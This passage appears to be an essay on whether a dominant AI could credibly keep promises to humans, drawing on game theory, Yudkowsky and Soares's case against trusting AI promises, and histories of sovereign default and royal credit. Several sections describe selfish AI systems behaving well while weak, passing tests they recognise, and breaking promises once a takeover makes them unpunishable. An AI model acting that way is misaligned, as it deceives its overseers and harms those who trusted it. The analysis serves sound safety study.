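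People behaved roughly as the theory predicts. Where they didn't, Camerer and Weigelt could explain the difference by supposing that players started with a "homemade prior", a belief that about 17% of borrowers would repay even when defaulting would earn them more. In the trust game with mines, a 17% prior would delay the first cheating until three periods before the end.

The support is limited. Later experimenters got similar results with the same payoffs, but when they changed the borrowers' payoffs, behaviour did not shift in the direction the theory predicts.

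People presumably get such beliefs from dealing with other people. It isn't clear that they should apply them to an AI system, even one that talks like a person. If they did so mistakenly, the mistake could protect most of them for a time, because a selfish ruler would have more trust to preserve, but it would harm the last people to leave.

### A clean record from a weak system

In the table above, the leavers' belief that the ruler is honest is the same with 11 periods left as with 500. The hundreds of promises kept in between don't change it, because a selfish ruler would have kept them too. Kept promises raise their belief only once a selfish ruler might break them, and by then it is dangerous to rely on the ruler's record.

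The main difficulty in judging an AI system by how it behaves before it has much power is that a selfish system may behave well then too. Suppose half of such systems are honest and always keep their promises, while a selfish one would keep its promises in 99% of the years in which it was weak. A century of kept promises would then raise the chance that a system was honest from 50% to only 73%. If a selfish system would never break a promise while it was weak, the chance would stay at 50%.

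A record is more informative when bad types can't imitate good ones. *Reputation Acquisition in Debt Markets* (Diamond, 1989) describes a market in which some borrowers have only safe projects, some have only risky ones, and some can choose. Lenders see only who defaults. If half the borrowers had only risky projects with an 80% chance of success each period, and the rest never defaulted, the risky group would make up less than 10% of those with no defaults after ten periods. Diamond finds that when borrowers with only risky projects are common at first, those who can choose may take risks early on and switch to safe projects once they have a good record to protect.

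Testing AI systems could similarly weed out the careless cheats. Suppose that out of 100 systems, 20 are honest, 70 are selfish and careless, and 10 are selfish but patient enough to wait for power. Once tests have caught the careless ones, the chance that a remaining system is honest rises from 20% to 67%. More tests of the same kind won't raise it further, because the patient systems pass them all.

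### Promises from an AI that is about to become dominant

In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, another part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a laboratory with a young AI. A reckless competitor is two months from building a superintelligence that would kill everyone and destroy the young AI too. The young AI promises that if people let it become a superintelligence, it will devote a significant share of the universe's resources to a future they would consider wonderful. Both sides would gain if it kept its word, but Yudkowsky and Soares think people should refuse.

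Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI would value promises for their own sake. Humans often keep promises that no longer benefit them, and they think this is because a general dislike of cheating was easier to evolve than a sense of exactly when cheating would benefit us. AI training is a different process and would probably produce different shortcuts. An AI that has become dominant also has no practical reason to keep its word because, in terms of the trust game, the takeover is the last period.

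Yudkowsky and Soares's argument doesn't require every AI to be selfish. Even if some would keep their promises, people couldn't tell which. They compare this to buying a used car for $8,000 when a working car is worth $10,000 to you and a broken one is worth nothing. Buying makes sense only if there is at least an 80% chance that the car works, so dishonest sellers can ruin the market for honest ones. A clever seller might also have both kinds of car and show the broken ones to customers who can't tell the difference. Likewise, an AI might keep its promises only to those who could have told in advance that it would break them.

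The AI could offer tools for reading its mind, but people would then have to know whether the tools worked. It might also be sincere but wrong about how it will behave later. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that few adults feel bound by promises they made at the age of four, and a superintelligence might feel the same about promises made by its younger self. If so, the AI changes type just as it becomes powerful, and its earlier record no longer shows how it will behave.

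### Agents that can read each other's reasoning

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that some agents could solve this problem. Researchers at their institute, MIRI, wrote programs that played a single round of the prisoner's dilemma after examining each other's code. One of these, FairBot, cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate. Two FairBots cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages.

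FairBot cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with it. Its choice doesn't depend on its opponent's past behavior or on having a future to protect. Even a selfish agent therefore has a reason to become trustworthy when the other side can read it. Yudkowsky and Soares say people could create the same incentive if they could work out what a young AI would do as a superintelligence, and released it only if it would keep its word. They think this is possible in principle but far beyond current understanding.

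I think the best reply is that people, unlike a car buyer, are building the thing they have to judge. They choose how to train the system, can study many copies of it, and can refuse to give it power until they are satisfied. If they were firm about this, a young AI that wanted power would have a reason to become easier to read. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, a post about deals between AI systems, similarly suggests that they might redesign themselves to be more transparent if this brought them better bargains.

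The strength of this reply depends on how good the checks are. Suppose a test passes 95% of honest systems and only 5% of selfish ones. If half of all systems are honest, a system that passes is 95% likely to be honest. If only 1 in 1,000 are honest, that likelihood falls below 2%. If selfish systems learn to recognise the test and also pass it 95% of the time, passing is no evidence of honesty. Developers who keep retraining a system until it passes might be teaching it to recognise the test and behave well only there.

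So the reply shows only that the problem could be solved. The post on commitment notes that researchers know how a worm's 302 neurons connect but still mostly can't explain its behaviour. It adds that an agent could secretly change something important in its surroundings and then make itself perfectly readable, and inspecting its mind might not reveal the change. The laboratory in Yudkowsky and Soares's example also can't risk waiting.

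### When checking could replace reputation

If the leavers could verify the enforcer's design well enough, reputation would no longer matter. The enforcer would leave their mines alone even if it gained nothing from them, nobody was watching and it was the last day. In the trust game, checking the design would have to establish a 50% chance that the enforcer is honest, or 99% for people who need that much certainty before they risk their homes.

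A check on whether the system is honest would have to show what the system would do when nobody could stop it, which nobody can observe while it is weak. The check would also have to cover any later versions the system might build. People would have to finish the check before the system became dominant, because afterwards the system could control their instruments and what they were allowed to inspect.

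A more capable system might do the checking. The post on commitment suggests that several AI systems could jointly build an arbitrator to verify their promises, with each watching to make sure that no other biased it. People could use an arbitrator like this once, before giving the enforcer any power, so it wouldn't have to survive as the enforcer's rival. But people would have to trust it, and its builders might all prefer an arbitrator that misled people.

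The post also suggests using a device so simple that outsiders can see what it will do. Its example is Soviet nuclear controls that sensor readings alone could presumably trigger. This works between rivals who can't reach each other's devices. But a singleton could dismantle anything within its reach, so the commitment has to be part of what the enforcer wants.

Partial checks would still help by strengthening reputation where they couldn't replace it. If inspecting the enforcer's design raised the leavers' belief in its honesty from 0.1% to 30%, a selfish enforcer in the trust game would start cheating two periods before the end instead of ten.

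## What borrowers and rulers beyond punishment have done

No government in history has been as safe from punishment as the enforcer. But some governments have owed money to people who could do nothing except refuse to lend again, and some monarchs were not subject to any court in their own country. Their conduct suggests how much reputation restrains the powerful in practice, though rivals and foreign lenders were always nearby and may explain some of that restraint.

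### American states beyond their creditors' reach

In the 25 years after 1815, American states sold bonds at home and abroad to pay for canals, railways and banks. By 1841 they owed $198 million. Eight states and the Territory of Florida stopped paying in 1841 and 1842 (Wallis, Sylla and Grinath, *Sovereign Debt and Repudiation*, 2004).

Foreign creditors could do very little when American states defaulted in the 1840s. English (1996), in *Understanding the Costs of Sovereign Default*, explains that the Eleventh Amendment kept them out of the federal courts. They also couldn't use military force or trade sanctions against a single state, because it belonged to a large, integrated nation. Their own governments were reluctant to help. The Rothschilds drafted a protest for the British minister in Washington to deliver, but the foreign secretary, Lord Palmerston, refused to send it. According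 to *The American States’ Debt Crisis of the 1840s* (2012), he said that people who bought foreign securities did so at their own risk.

English found that most states eventually repaid in full anyway, apparently to keep their access to capital markets. This may be the cleanest historical evidence that reputation can work without sanctions. However, "most" describes the indebted states better than it describes the defaulters. Wallis and colleagues count 21 indebted states and territories, 12 of which never defaulted. Five of the other nine repudiated all or part of their debts. *Debt, Default, and Revenue Structure* counts four repudiations and three substantial renegotiations, which would leave only two defaulters that simply caught up on their payments.

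*Repudiation in Antebellum Mississippi* reports English's finding that defaulters with small debts per head tended to resume payment and make up the missed interest, while those with large debts tended to settle for less than they owed or repudiate. This roughly fits the condition for restraint, since a larger debt raises the gain from not paying without making future credit more valuable.

Mississippi was an exception because it repudiated its debt despite owing relatively little per head. Wallis and colleagues explain that states repudiated when they felt they were victims of corruption, and that every repudiation involved money borrowed for banks. Mississippi had issued bonds to its banks, which were supposed to cover the payments out of their dividends, and it had never planned to raise taxes to pay them. Its voters could therefore tell themselves that the debt wasn't really theirs. An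 enforcer might find a similar excuse for seizing the leavers' mines if it could persuade its subjects that the leavers had acquired them by fraud. The subjects might then learn less from the seizure about how the enforcer would treat them.

In *State v. Johnson* (1853), Mississippi's highest court ruled for a bondholder, but the state still refused to pay. Monaco, which held some of the repudiated bonds, tried to sue the state in 1933. McGrane's *Repudiation of State Debts* records that the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the attempt the following year.

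The crisis damaged the credit of all American states, including those that had paid. Yet *Credible Commitments and Constitutional Constraints* reports that many defaulters returned to the capital markets fairly quickly and on favourable terms. A state has less reason to repay if other states' defaults damage its credit anyway and it can soon borrow again after its own.

English's evidence also leaves open why the states didn't default and save the money, as Bulow and Rogoff's theorem implies they should have. Perhaps a legislature that saved for the next canal could not stop its successor from spending the money. An AI system with stable objectives wouldn't have this problem, so it might need lenders less than an elected government does.

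These states had peers. Lenders could buy Massachusetts bonds instead, and settlers who disliked one state's finances could move to another. The states' only power over a banker in London was to refuse to pay him, whereas the enforcer can take property that nobody has lent it.

### The king of Spain and his bankers

Philip II of Spain, who reigned from 1556 to 1598, ruled one of the most powerful empires in history and stopped payments to his bankers four times. In *Lending to the Borrower from Hell*, Drelichman and Voth studied 438 loan contracts from 1566 to 1600 to find out why bankers kept lending to him.

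Philip needed credit badly. He was at war in every year of his reign, and silver from the Americas brought in 40% of his revenue in some years and almost nothing in others. Saving for the lean years was risky, because foreign bankers sometimes kept his deposits. In 1567 a Genoese banker, Tomás de Marín, accepted 300,000 ducats from him in Milan and failed to return them. Philip therefore had no equivalent of the reliable Swiss bankers who make default so attractive in theory.

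In September 1575 Philip II of Spain stopped paying 12.3 million ducats of debt, almost twice his annual revenue. The Genoese, who provided about two-thirds of his short-term loans, stopped lending, and so did everyone else. His officials offered some bankers better treatment of their old loans in return for new ones. Several negotiated, but nobody made a separate deal then or after the default of 1596.

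Drelichman and Voth attribute this discipline to how the Genoese lent. Families formed overlapping partnerships, pledged one another's bonds as collateral and collected one another's debts. For example, Lucián Centurión and Agustín Spinola lent the king 80,000 ducats in 1569 and were to receive half the repayment through other Genoese bankers. If the two men had later made a separate deal with the king, those bankers could have kept that half.

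Settlements boycotting the enforcer could use the same device to stop any of them from giving in first. Each would store its spare parts or savings with several others and forfeit them if it resumed trade on its own. The enforcer could offer to make up the loss, but it would then have to pay more for each settlement it won over.

Philip exempted the Fuggers, a German banking family, from the 1575 default because he needed them to move money to his army in Flanders. When their agent in Spain proposed a new loan in 1576, Hans Fugger wrote to his brother that the agent must be stopped, because the Spaniards would "suck us dry" and then treat the family like the Genoese. The Fuggers made no new loan until 1580.

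Drelichman and Voth see this as an example of Kletzer and Wright's "cheat the cheater," but the model fits only partly. In it, the defaulter abandons its new lender because the old one offers better terms. In his letter, Hans Fugger expresses a simpler fear, that a king who had cheated one group of bankers would cheat the next. This fear is more useful to leavers because it can deter new partners even if the enforcer's earlier victims have nothing left to offer.

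The bankers also refused to transfer money to Flanders as a sanction. The army there mutinied in 1576 and sacked Antwerp, and the historian James Conklin later argued that this pressure forced the king to settle. Drelichman and Voth disagree. They calculate that other bankers and the king's own shipments still got about 1.25 million ducats a year to Flanders, compared with an average of 1.1 million in the four years before the default. In their view, the king gave way because he had lost access to loans.

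| | Default of 1575 | Default of 1596 |
|---|---|---|
| Debt affected | 12.3 million ducats | 5.4 million ducats |
| Share of one year's revenue | About 190% | 62% |
| Bankers' average loss | 38% | 20% |
| Year of settlement | 1577 | 1597 |

The first settlement came with a new loan of 4.2 million ducats, and according to a summary of Drelichman and Voth's later book, Philip could borrow again within a year or two of each default. The bankers' refusal to lend may explain why he paid them at all, but perhaps not why he settled when he did. His sales-tax revenue almost tripled between 1575 and 1576, and far more silver than usual arrived in 1577, so he may have settled then because he suddenly had more money.

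The Genoese and the Fuggers had homes outside Philip's kingdom, so he couldn't simply take their fortunes. None of his enemies punished his defaults, but they made his credit valuable because he had to borrow to fight them. A singleton has no such wars to pay for, so it lacks Philip's main reason to value his credit.

### Larger losses and later credit

For decades, economists found that defaults had little effect on a government's later borrowing costs and that defaulters often regained credit within two years. Cruces and Trebesch (2011), in *Sovereign Defaults*, suspected that these studies had missed the penalty by treating all defaults alike. They estimated creditors' losses in all 180 debt restructurings between governments and their foreign banks or bondholders from 1970 to 2010.

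Their preferred measure compares the present value of the new debt with that of the old, using the same interest rate for both:

loss = 1 − (value of new debt ÷ value of old debt).

If creditors swap bonds worth 80 for bonds worth 50, they lose 37.5%. The average loss was 37%, but in half the cases the loss was below 23% or above 53%.

Governments whose creditors lost more in a restructuring had worse credit afterwards. When creditors lost an extra 22 percentage points, the government's bonds paid about 1.5 percentage points more interest in the first year after the restructuring and 0.7 points more in the fourth and fifth. The government was also about 50% less likely to return to the international capital markets in any given year.

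The extra interest is too small to deter default by itself. A government that owes 100 saves 22 by imposing the larger loss. If it then borrowed another 100 and paid an extra 1.5 points on it for five years, the extra interest would total only 7.5. If anything deters default, it must therefore be mainly exclusion from the market. A country that imposes a large loss may also be in deeper trouble than others, and lenders might avoid it for that reason. Cruces and Trebesch adjust for lasting differences between countries and for worldwide changes from year to year, but these adjustments don't account for a crisis confined to one country.

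Estimates that show a quick return to credit start counting the years of exclusion only once the restructuring is complete. Aguiar and Amador cite a study of 90 defaults in which restructuring took eight years on average, and the median country's debt was 5% larger relative to its economy at the end than when it defaulted. Default may therefore cost a country more, and gain it less, than the quick return to credit suggests.

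Some defaults were not excusable in Grossman and Van Huyck's sense. More than a third of the 169 defaults in a sample that Aguiar and Amador describe began when the country's income was at or above its trend.

Economists still disagree about whether governments repay debts to protect their credit or their trade. In *Reputation and International Cooperation* (2007), Michael Tomz argued that they do it to protect their credit. As Drelichman and Voth summarise his findings, direct sanctions were rare, and governments that kept paying in the 1930s cared mainly about future loans. Handbooks for investors discussed a borrower's repayment record but not the threat of trade sanctions.

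Bulow (2002), in *First World Governments and Third World Debt*, continued to reject the idea that a record of repayment could support lending. He attributed the costs of default to foreign courts, lost trade and damage to the country's own financial system. But he credited Tomz with debunking one popular trade explanation, that Argentina paid its debts in the 1930s because of a treaty on beef exports to Britain.

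The trade statistics are ambiguous. Drelichman and Voth cite Andrew Rose's finding that, over fifty years, trade between debtor and creditor countries fell during debt renegotiations. They also cite an earlier study that found few governments interfering with debtors' trade. Trade can fall without anyone intending to punish the debtor, for instance because banks stop financing shipments.

Cruces and Trebesch's results give some support to Tomz. If sanctions alone made lending safe, a country that had settled its old debts should be able to borrow as much as one that had never defaulted. In their data, lenders still treated countries differently after settlement, depending on how much earlier creditors had lost. Bulow's explanation would be worse for the leavers than Tomz's, because a singleton faces no foreign courts and may not need foreign trade.

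### French kings who paid for being above the law

A king's subjects resemble the leavers more than foreign bankers do, because he can take things from them that they never lent him. Hilton Root's *Tying the King's Hands* (1989) argues that this power made pre-Revolutionary French kings worse credit risks. No court could force the king to pay, and the crown had often broken its promises, so lenders charged him higher interest than they charged his wealthy subjects.

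Suppose lenders want an average return of 5% and see a 5% chance each year that the king will repudiate everything. They have to charge him about 10.5%. If that chance fell to 1%, they could charge 6.1%. He would save more than 4 a year on a debt of 100, but only by becoming less able to cheat.

Root describes how the crown borrowed through corporate bodies such as provincial estates, guilds and companies of officeholders. Such a body raised money in its own name, and lenders could hold it to its contracts. A king who cheated it would face a whole organisation instead of scattered individuals, and he would need that organisation again for his next loan. Merchant guilds protected foreign traders in a similar way.

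The enforcer could copy this by letting a body of its own subjects guarantee the leavers' property and pay compensation for any seizure. But such a guarantee is only as strong as the ruler's need for the guarantor. French kings needed new loans for their wars with Britain and other powers, yet they could still act against corporate bodies when they chose. Louis XVI's minister Turgot abolished the Paris guilds in 1776, though the crown restored them within months, after he lost office. An enforcer that didn't need to borrow could abolish its guarantors permanently.

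### Chinese emperors who taxed lightly

Chinese emperors of the Qing dynasty (1644–1912) had fewer limits on their power than European kings but raised much less tax as a share of the economy. Debin Ma and Jared Rubin explain this in *The Paradox of Power* (2019) without assuming that the emperors were generous.

In their model, an emperor depends on officials to collect his taxes. If he demands a lot, the officials have an excuse to take even more from the peasants and keep the difference. He could try to buy their honesty with high salaries, but he can't credibly promise to leave their savings alone in a crisis. Suppose an official needs to expect 80 from an honest career before he will give up graft, and there is a 40% chance that the emperor will confiscate his savings. The emperor would then have to pay him about 133, and the larger fortune would be even more tempting to confiscate.

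The emperor therefore asks for little tax, pays his officials low salaries and lets them collect unrecorded fees. The officials accept this because he can't see how much they take, so he doesn't know how much there is to confiscate. Ma and Rubin conclude that a weak administration could suit an absolute ruler because it substituted for a believable promise not to confiscate.

This is worrying for people who rely on the enforcer, because an AI system that runs a whole order would probably be very good at monitoring it. Such a ruler would have to choose not to watch, for example by keeping its sensors out of the leavers' territory. It could install them later, but that would take time and be visible, so the leavers might have a chance to move what they could.

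The Chinese case also makes a clean record harder to interpret. An emperor who takes little from his subjects may seem to value their trust when he simply can't find their money. The same problem arises in the leavers' early years, when the enforcer leaves their scattered machinery alone partly because it is hard to collect.

Of all the rulers here, the Chinese emperors probably came closest to having no peers, at least during the long periods when no neighbour was a serious threat. On Ma and Rubin's account, ignorance was the main limit on what the emperors took. But they still depended on human officials and had to worry about rebellion. The Taiping rebels held much of southern China for more than a decade in the nineteenth century.

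### A broken promise that cost very little

Many American bonds in the early twentieth century, including the federal government's own, contained a gold clause, which promised payment in gold coin of a fixed weight and purity or its equivalent. In June 1933 Congress cancelled all such clauses. President Roosevelt then raised the official price of gold from $20.67 an ounce to $35. A creditor owed $100 under a gold clause should then have received about $169 in the new dollars but got $100.

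Bondholders sued, and in February 1935 the Supreme Court ruled against them five to four. It held that Congress had no power to break the government's promise on its own bonds, but that the bondholder in the case had not shown any loss he could recover. Prices had fallen so far during the Depression that $100 still bought at least as much as when he had lent it. Roosevelt had prepared a speech explaining why he would not comply if the government lost.

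The United States seems to have suffered very little for this. Sebastian Edwards, in *American Default* (2018), reports that investors kept buying new government bonds, and he compares the episode to an excusable default. The economist Randall Kroszner found that corporate bonds, as well as shares, rose in price when the court announced its decision. Debts 69% larger would have bankrupted many companies, so even their creditors could gain by giving up the clause.

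Several things made the government easy to forgive. Everyone could see the emergency, the law applied to all creditors, and most of them were Americans who would go on using dollars. Many other countries had already left the gold standard or were about to, so investors had few safer promises to choose from. The government still faced elections and a court that nearly ruled against it.

Leavers who had prepared for a sudden raid on one settlement might find it harder to resist a breach made through general law. The enforcer could declare an emergency and pass a law that reduced everyone's property rights at once, including those of its own subjects. The leavers might still lose much more than the others if they owned most of the mines. Subjects who had accepted the emergency as justification for their own losses would have little reason to treat the leavers' losses as a betrayal.

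### Why a leading power might limit its own threats

The closest present-day parallel is a country that others depend on for trade or finance. Christopher Clayton, Matteo Maggiori and Jesse Schreger study such a hegemon in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (2024). Their hegemon coerces other countries by threatening to cut them off. Those countries can foresee this, so they may reduce their dependence in advance, even though doing so makes them poorer. The hegemon can therefore gain by committing to demand less.

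Suppose a country gets 10 a year if it relies fully on the hegemon, but only 2 if the hegemon then cuts it off. The hegemon can demand up to 8. If the country builds its own alternatives first, it gets 7 with the hegemon's trade and 6 without it, so the hegemon can demand only 1. A country that expects the worst will build the alternatives, since 6 is better than 2.

If the hegemon can convincingly promise to take no more than 3, the country keeps 7 and has no reason to diversify. The hegemon then gets 3 a year instead of 1. It is still tempted to take 8 once and get 1 a year afterwards, but it does better to keep its promise if its discount factor δ is at least 5/7 (about 0.714).

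The hegemon's restraint depends on the country having a decent alternative. If building one would leave the country with only 1, it would rely on the hegemon even if it expected to lose 8 every year, and the hegemon would gain nothing from promising restraint. Leavers who cannot live without the enforcer are in that position. They would be safer if they developed their own supplies early, but they would lose some of the benefits of trading with the enforcer.

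A little diversification can go a long way. In a standard model of trade, if a country buys a share s of some input from the hegemon, losing that supply raises the input's cost by (1 − s)^(−1/(σ−1)) − 1. Here σ measures how easily buyers can substitute one supplier's goods for another's. With σ = 5, the results are:

| Share bought from the hegemon | Rise in cost if it cuts off supply |
|---|---|
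| 50% | 19% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 95% | 111% |
| 99% | 216% |

A country that buys 20% of its supplies elsewhere instead of 5% thus cuts the possible damage by more than half. Clayton and colleagues estimate that countries could gain much of the security they want by diversifying in a few key sectors, without breaking up world trade. But the possible damage grows without limit as the hegemon's share approaches 100%, and a singleton may supply everything.

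Recent evidence suggests that countries are hedging against American pressure without abandoning the United States. After Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022, other central banks bought unusually large amounts of gold, which they can store at home. The European Central Bank's 2025 report on the international role of the euro put gold at 20% of the world's official reserves at the end of 2024, compared with 16% for the euro and 46% for the dollar. Gold's share grew partly because its price rose, but central banks also bought more than 1,000 tonnes that year, about twice their annual average in the previous decade.

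The dollar's share of the world's foreign-currency reserves fell from about 57.8% to 56.3% in the second quarter of 2025, but the International Monetary Fund calculated that exchange-rate movements accounted for more than 90% of the fall.

Trade policy has followed a similar pattern. In January 2026 the European Union signed an agreement with the South American bloc Mercosur and concluded negotiations with India. American tariffs probably contributed to both agreements, although talks with Mercosur had begun in 1999 and those with India in 2007.

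Lenders can react much faster than trading partners. When the United States announced sweeping tariffs in April 2025, investors sold its government bonds, and the interest rate on ten-year bonds rose from about 4% to 4.5% within a week. That same week, the government suspended most of the higher tariffs for 90 days. Fear of the bond market was probably not its only reason. Investors could sell only because they had other places to put their money.

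### A promise to people who could flee to a rival

In all these cases the powerful party had lenders beyond its reach, rivals to fight or subjects who could resist. Most also had successors to think about. A king who ruined his credit left his heir to fight the next war without it, and a legislature's default might still hurt its voters decades later. Lenders, rivals, subjects and successors each gave the ruler some reason to keep a promise, and the historical record has no ruler who lacked all of them.

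The record is also probably biased towards rulers with something to lose. Banks and merchants who can go elsewhere get written contracts, and their archives survive. A ruler with complete power over a people has less need to promise them anything, so historians may have no promises to compare with what the ruler did.

French Protestants had a promise much like the leavers'. The Edict of Nantes, which Henry IV issued in 1598 and declared perpetual and irrevocable, granted them rights of worship and several fortified towns. They had just fought the crown in a long civil war and still had soldiers. By 1629 the crown had defeated them and ended their military privileges, and in 1685 Louis XIV revoked the edict. He also forbade ordinary Protestants to leave France and confiscated the property of those who fled.

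Perhaps 150,000 to 200,000 escaped anyway, many of them skilled craftsmen and merchants. England, the Dutch Republic and Brandenburg took them in and gained their skills, and some of the refugees later fought against Louis. The prospect of that loss had not stopped him. If his kingdom had covered the whole world, the refugees would have had nowhere to go and he would have lost even less.
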